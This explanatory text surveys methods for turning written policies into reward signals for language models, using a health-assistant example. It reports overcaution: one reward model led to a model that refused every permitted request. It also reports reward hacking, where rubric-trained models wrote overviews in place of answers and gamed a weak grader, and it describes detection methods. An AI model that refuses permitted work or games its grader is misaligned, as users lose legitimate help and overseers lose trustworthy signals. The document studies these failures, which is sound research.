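Other alterations change how strict a rule is. An AI system lists the kinds of violation within a category, orders them by severity, and writes lenient guidelines that forbid only the worst few and strict ones that forbid most of them. The researchers check each pair of guidelines with a classifier and keep the pair only if they can be confident that the strict version catches more than 95% of what the lenient one catches. The reward model learns to score the same response as safer under the lenient version.

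BeaverTails compares two responses under one policy, while this method compares two policies on one response. In both cases, the model learns where the boundary lies from the labels and degrees of harm from the rankings. The new comparisons need no human raters, but some are wrong. The researchers inspected 100 pairs of guidelines and found the intended order was right in 85.

The reward model adapted well to some policies that were not in its training data. On CoSApien, a test with 200 cases, it had an F1 score of 0.946, while the best of the other models scored 0.869. F1 penalises both missed violations and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. On DynaBench, which has longer and more complex policies, the reward model scored 0.758, only slightly better than the 0.734 of the Llama model it started from.

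Jiang and colleagues also used it to train a small Mistral model for five policies. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. It produced the best combined result on every policy. With one of the two training algorithms, however, the model was less safe on all five policies than when plain Llama supplied the safety score. On one policy, safety was 0.77 instead of 0.92. The researchers attribute such gaps to excessive caution in the model trained with Llama's scores.

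That trade doesn't suit R1, though it may suit a film company. If A scores 0.3 for safety and 5 for helpfulness, its product is 1.5. A refusal like C, with scores of 0.99 and 1, gets only 0.99. The health company would have to put a threshold on the safety score before multiplying.

Deleting a rule from the policy also has less effect than a developer might expect. Under the full policy, the reward model flagged as unsafe 84% of BeaverTails answers that broke a single rule. When the researchers deleted the relevant rule, it still flagged about 72%, presumably because it had learned general ideas of harm in training. When they replaced the rule with one that explicitly allowed the content, it flagged about 14%. To let the assistant repeat a prescribed dose, the health company should therefore write an explicit permission instead of just deleting part of R1, and then check the new scores against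 cases labelled by its own policy team.

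## Yes-or-no rule checks used directly as a reward

A reward model learns the rules from judgements that raters made before reinforcement learning began. If those judgements rarely cover a certain kind of response, the reward model has to extrapolate to score it. A developer can avoid this by having an AI grader check every new response against the rules during training. For the health assistant, the grader reads each response along with a question such as "Does the response give a personal dose?" It returns a yes or no, or a probability of yes, and a formula turns the results into a reward.

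Training Sparrow's rule classifier took thousands of human labels. When yes-or-no checks are used directly as a reward, the grader is usually an existing language model with written instructions, and people label a much smaller set of responses to check its answers. If the health company changes R1, it can rewrite the question and check the grader again without collecting new comparisons.

### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

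*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI tried this method. The models are old, but the paper explains each step in detail. Its example policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Depending on the request, the model had to comply (for example, when asked to classify a hateful text), refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy and encourage the user to seek help.

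The researchers broke the policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They had found that language models are more accurate at answering these narrow questions than at rating a response against a whole policy. Whether a proposition counts for or against a response depends on the request. For example, the response must say that the model cannot help when the request calls for a brief refusal, but should not say so when the request is permitted.

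Combinations of propositions sort responses into five classes. The last column shows where the health assistant's responses might go.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | The desired behaviour | D |
| Minimum acceptable style | The desired behaviour with faults of style | D with needless commentary |
| Unacceptable | Undesired behaviour, but nothing disallowed | C |
| Illogical | Does not follow from the conversation | A remark about pizza |
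| Disallowed | Contains disallowed content | A and B |

The grader reads a response and one proposition, and the reward can use the grader's probability of answering "yes" as an input. The researchers also calculate a probability for each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescaling the results. This gives 18 to 23 numbers per response, depending on the type of request. A and B fall into the same class, but the proposition about judgmental language still distinguishes them.

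To check the grader, the researchers labelled 518 responses themselves and revised its instructions until its answers matched theirs well. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, was right 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. The largest was better at spotting disallowed content (96.9%) than at judging whether a response fully answered the request (82.9%). Accuracy may be lower on new responses because the researchers tuned the instructions on much of the same set.

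### From answers to a reward

The total reward adds the grader's answers to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $r$ comes from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's numbers, and $w_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the disallowed content. The policy supplies the order, so nobody had to rank them. For a better response $y_b$ and a worse one $y_w$, the loss is

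$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_b)\big)$$

This is a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose C should rank above A, but the helpfulness model scores A at 3 and C at 0. The loss is then 4. If "gives a personal dose" has a weight of −4 and the grader is certain that A gives one, A's total falls to −1 and the loss falls to zero.

Raising the penalty further then doesn't improve the fit, so an answer with a dose could still score higher than C if it is more helpful or if the grader was unsure about the dose. The penalty for breaking the rule is finite, as it is with comparisons, but here the developer can read it and change it. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

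### Which model was safer?

For a baseline, Mu and colleagues gave the same prompts to raters who had worked with similar policies for several months. The raters collected four responses to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7, with 7 for a perfect refusal of a forbidden request and 1 for disallowed content. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons and trained a reward model on these comparisons and the helpfulness data.

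Members of the research team who knew the policy well then judged responses from three models without knowing which model wrote each response. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages.

| Safety training | No disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings turned into comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
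| Rule checks | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule checks give the best balance as measured by F1, so a company that cares as much about wrongly refusing requests as about producing disallowed content should prefer them. But the model with no safety training also has a higher F1 than the model trained on human data, which was the only one that produced no disallowed content. If a prohibition is absolute, as R1 is, the model trained on human data is the better choice, even though it refused about 15% of permitted requests.

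The difference is clearer on prompts that invite violations, because most prompts in the human evaluation were permitted requests that gave the models few chances to break a rule. The researchers also used 790 unsafe prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. By automatic grading, 4.0% of the rule-based model's responses contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the human-data model and 30.7% for the model with no safety training. The human-data model also scored better on two other automatic tools, by 3 to 4 percentage points. On 198 permitted prompts that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the rule-based model answered 99.5% and the human-data model 95.5%.

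Rule checks can be stricter than this. In a further test on smaller models, the researchers set the class weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response through −1/3 for an unacceptable one to −1 for a disallowed one. When they multiplied these weights by ten, the model was about as safe as the human-data baseline and refused far fewer permitted requests. In the health assistant example, the original weights give A, the answer with the dose, a total of 2 and C a total of −0.3, so A wins. With the larger weights, A gets −7 and C gets −3.3, so C wins. A company with an absolute rule should therefore set the penalty for breaking it by hand instead of accepting the fitted one.

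### The model that refused everything

The human-data model in these results was the second attempt. The first refused every permitted request in the evaluation set and had a perfect safety score, since a model that always refuses never produces disallowed content.

Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the selection of responses. They had told raters to collect varied responses but hadn't said how many permitted requests should have a refusal among their four responses, and only about a third did. As a result, the data contained three times as many refusals ranked as good (on forbidden requests) as refusals ranked as bad (on permitted ones). The reward model learned to give an unnecessary refusal almost the same score as a helpful answer. A model that always refused lost very little on permitted requests and scored well on forbidden ones.

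The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but the imbalance in it was enough to make the trained model refuse everything. To fix this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each permitted request with a refusal from a list of about 50. After retraining, the model no longer refused everything.

The raters' scores were correct, but even perfect scoring of the responses they saw wouldn't have prevented the model's failure, because nobody had scored a refusal of those requests. Keeping the 1-to-7 scores instead of converting them wouldn't have helped, for the same reason. A rule check avoids the problem because the grader judges whatever the model writes. The first time the health assistant refuses to explain the pill, the check on R3 lowers its reward.

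That advantage comes from judging new responses during training, and a grader giving overall scores from 1 to 7 would have it too. The researchers didn't test such a grader, so their results can't show how much of the improvement comes from yes-or-no questions.

Several other differences prevent a clean comparison of formats. People judged the baseline's responses, while an AI grader judged the rule-based model's. The two models learned from different example answers, and the synthetic examples alone moderately improved safety. People sorted the baseline's prompts into permitted and forbidden, while an automatic system sorted the rule-based model's, and people and the system disagreed on 15% of the prompts that the system had marked as permitted. The baseline's over-refusal rate also depends on how many refusals the researchers added by hand. The internal automatic tests used the same propositions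 as the rule-based model's training, but the human evaluation did not.

In a more controlled test, adding rule checks to the reward model already trained on the human safety data cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points, so the checks added something that the comparisons lacked.

### Principles taken from written feedback

The 21 propositions came from people who already had a policy, whereas *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extracted yes-or-no judgements from ordinary written feedback. The NVIDIA team called this method reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. They started with about 41,000 prompts, each with two responses and up to three paragraphs of comments on each response. They then used a language model to list the principles each rater had applied, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", with a yes or no for each and the supporting passage from the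 comments.

The researchers filtered these judgements, which cut the number of principles from about 1.2 million to 100,000, or 33,000 after merging duplicates. They first removed principles without a plausible supporting passage, those that a response only partly satisfied, and general remarks about helpfulness. Then they kept a principle only if every other rater of the same response had mentioned something close in meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extractions, and the majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

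This filter suits common qualities such as clarity, but it could discard rare violations. If two raters noticed the dose in A and the third praised its tone, the filter would discard the observation about the dose. A company enforcing R1 should ask every rater about the dose directly.

The team trained a reward model to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, a response and a principle. With $p$ as the probability of "Yes", the reward is

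$$R = \log p - \log(1-p)$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of 0, 0.9 gives 2.2 and 0.1 gives −2.2. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, this reward is meaningful for a single response. The table compares the model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between the same responses. The first two tests mostly concern correctness. PrincipleBench is a new test that uses pairs of responses where three raters agreed that one satisfied a principle and the other did not.

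| Test | Bradley-Terry | Principle chosen for each category | Always "accuracy of information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 70.9 |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5 | 91.6 | – |

The third column overstates the format's advantage because the researchers told the model which principle to apply in each category of test. For RM-Bench's safety questions, they used "safety compliance" when the right answer was a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" otherwise, so the principle revealed part of the answer. With one fixed principle, the model still led by 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench.

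The Bradley-Terry model did better on RM-Bench's easy pairs (89.2 against 85.5) and slightly better in mathematics. On PrincipleBench, it was better at judging whether a response was accurate (91.5 against 89.4) and whether it met all the prompt's requirements (90.7 against 90.0). PrincipleBench has only 487 pairs, so the overall lead of 2.1 points is about ten pairs and could easily be chance. The test also leaves out pairs in which both responses fail, so it measures how well a model ranks responses, not whether it can recognise that both answers are forbidden.

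The researchers then used both kinds of reward to train Qwen3-32B, an open language model.

| Training | MT-Bench | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.38 | 44.0 | 67.6 |
| Bradley-Terry reward | 9.45 | 47.5 | 67.4 |
| Yes-or-no principles | 9.50 | 55.6 | 70.3 |

These gains are larger, but the two reward models differed in more than feedback format. The principle-based model generated step-by-step reasoning before each verdict, while the Bradley-Terry model produced a score immediately. The principle-based model also took about 17 times as much compute to train. The researchers then used a faster version of their principle-based reward to train a Llama model, whose Arena Hard score rose from 5.7 to 11.9. They reported no Bradley-Terry run from the same starting model, so neither experiment isolates the effect of the format.

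During this training, Wang and colleagues scored the responses to each prompt on the one principle attached to it. That works for improving general quality, but it would be dangerous for enforcing a policy, because an answer could be rewarded for its clarity when nobody had checked whether it gave a dose.

### Rules recovered from preferences

A company can also derive rules from comparisons. In *AUTORULE*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had a reasoning model explain 256 preferences from UltraFeedback, extracted rules from its explanations, and merged the duplicates. During training, a small grader checked each response against every rule. The reward was the rescaled share of rules that the response satisfied plus an ordinary reward model's score.

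The trained model had a length-corrected win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 16.8% for the best baseline. Much of this gain depended on an instruction for the grader to answer "yes" only if a response was also concise. Without that instruction, the corrected win rate fell to 16.5%, although the uncorrected rate rose. The result is therefore weak evidence that the extracted rules themselves help.

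The grader was also somewhat inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong asked it the same question 100 times with random sampling, it gave its more common answer about 84% of the time on average. They turned random sampling off for training, which makes the answers repeatable but not necessarily correct.

Averaging has the same weakness as Sparrow's training. AutoRule multiplied the share of satisfied rules by 10, so breaking one rule out of three would lower the reward by 3.3 points, but breaking one out of 25 would lower it by only 0.4. The extracted rules also describe what people already prefer, so if raters tend to overlook doses in friendly answers, no rule will cover doses. The method could still help a company find unwritten habits among its raters, such as a liking for long disclaimers.

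Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, used rule scores to label comparisons. A small model chose the five safety rules, out of 100, on which two responses seemed to differ most. An AI grader scored both responses on those rules, and the one with the higher average became the preferred response. A reward model trained on 1,000 such pairs scored 95.1 on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 93.4 when GPT-4 chose the preferred responses directly and 93.9 when the grader applied all 100 rules.

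The gain came from prompts that call for a refusal. On prompts that sound dangerous but should be answered, the model scored 93.2, below the 96.0 it reached with GPT-4's direct choices. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's human comparisons. The pool contained only safety rules and nothing like R3, so the labels unsurprisingly favoured caution.

### Checklists and ordinary reward models

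Later work extends rule checks beyond safety with a rubric, or checklist, written for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual reward as a weighted sum of the response's scores on the rubric's criteria.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test of checklists. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user instructions by looking at responses of varying quality and listing ways a response could fail. A grader then scored responses on each item from 0 to 100, with help from a program for items such as word counts. One baseline used the same grader with nearly the same prompt but no checklist. Two others used well-known reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The table shows results for a small Qwen model on two instruction-following tests.

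| Source of feedback | IFEval (average) | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Same grader with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

Asking the same grader specific questions clearly helped. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also reports that checklist rewards beat absolute ratings by AI graders. The advantage over reward models is less general. Both tests consist of explicit requirements, which checklists measure. Skywork won by a large margin on AlpacaEval, which uses ordinary requests.

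The checklist experiment converted its scores into comparisons instead of using them directly as a reward. The researchers combined the item scores, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item, and trained on which response had scored higher. Like any comparison, this discards the threshold. *LexReward* (2026), a project on Chinese law, makes the same conversion because rubrics often give identical scores to answers of different quality. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the pairs can learn finer distinctions.

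Responses can also tie when the policy treats the difference between them as decisive, as with A and C, which each break one rule. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses the general problem by using the whole pattern of answers to estimate a response's quality. This method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard one across four tests, but it assumes that every criterion reflects the same underlying quality. R1 and R3 do not, since giving a dose can make an answer more complete.

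Another option is to learn the weights from rankings, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes. For two of three model families, the resulting reward agreed with ordinary reward models about as well as those reward models agreed with each other. The paper cautions that closer agreement isn't necessarily desirable. If ordinary reward models underrate a prohibition, a company wants its own reward to differ from theirs.

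### Gaming the checklist

A model trained on a checklist learns to satisfy the grader, which it can sometimes do without following the rule. In early runs of the checklist experiment, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring a direct reply in a suitable tone and without unnecessary material.

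Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how such gaming grows. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and asked three frontier models whether they agreed. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three rejected.

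| Grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, most of the progress the weak grader counted was false. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when a response met half of a two-part criterion, inferred statements that the response never made, or accepted content that was on topic but missed the specific point. A criterion such as "declines to give a dose and says whom to call" is prone to the first mistake, so the company should split it into two questions.

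Even when the strong grader was used in training, AI judges who rated answers without the medical rubrics preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts. When the same judges saw the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8%. On 1-to-7 scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

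Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by rewarding content. About 90% of their weight went to things a response should include, and less than 9% to errors or content it should avoid. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the weights. The judges were also AI models in both cases.

The same imbalance would be serious for R1. Suppose a checklist gives equal weight to nine items to include and one that forbids a dose. A long answer that covers all nine and gives a dose scores 90%, while a version of D that covers seven and gives no dose scores 80%. As with any weighted sum, the prohibition needs a much larger weight or a hard threshold.

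A company can detect when a model is gaming its grader by having a stronger grader recheck some responses throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a growing gap between the two graders' scores as the warning sign. A constant gap may only mean that one grader is more lenient. The stronger grader can be wrong too, so the policy team should also label some responses from late in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave graders known biases so they could identify when a model began to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

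### Can checks capture good judgement?

Some critics would say that these failures are unavoidable, because good conduct can't be reduced to a list of checks. Suppose a user tells the health assistant that they took two pills by mistake and now feel faint. A response could explain what the pill does, give no dose, avoid lecturing and suggest asking a pharmacist tomorrow. It would pass all three rules, but it would be a terrible answer because the user may need help immediately. The company could add a rule about emergencies, but it would soon find another case that its rules don't cover.

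Mu and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that rule checks are harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, and propose combining the checks with human preferences, as their own reward did. On permitted requests, the checks discouraged refusals and other obvious faults, while the helpfulness model scored the quality of the answer. When they removed the helpfulness score from safety-related prompts, over-refusals rose slightly.

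The two signals can complement each other. Raters who compare answers for the user who feels faint would probably choose the one that urges immediate help, and the check on R1 wouldn't interfere because neither answer gives a dose. But the preference data must not reward violations. OpenAI's helpfulness comparisons contained no unsafe requests, so raters couldn't choose a forbidden answer, as some of Sparrow's raters may have done.

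Adding preferences doesn't help when it is unclear whether a response breaks the rule. Telling this user not to take any more pills tonight could count as sensible emergency advice or as personal dosing advice, with a dose of zero. If the grader answers "yes", the response gets the full penalty, however strongly raters prefer it. The company has to decide what R1 means in such cases, write the decision into the grader's instructions, and add examples to the set of responses that its staff have labelled.
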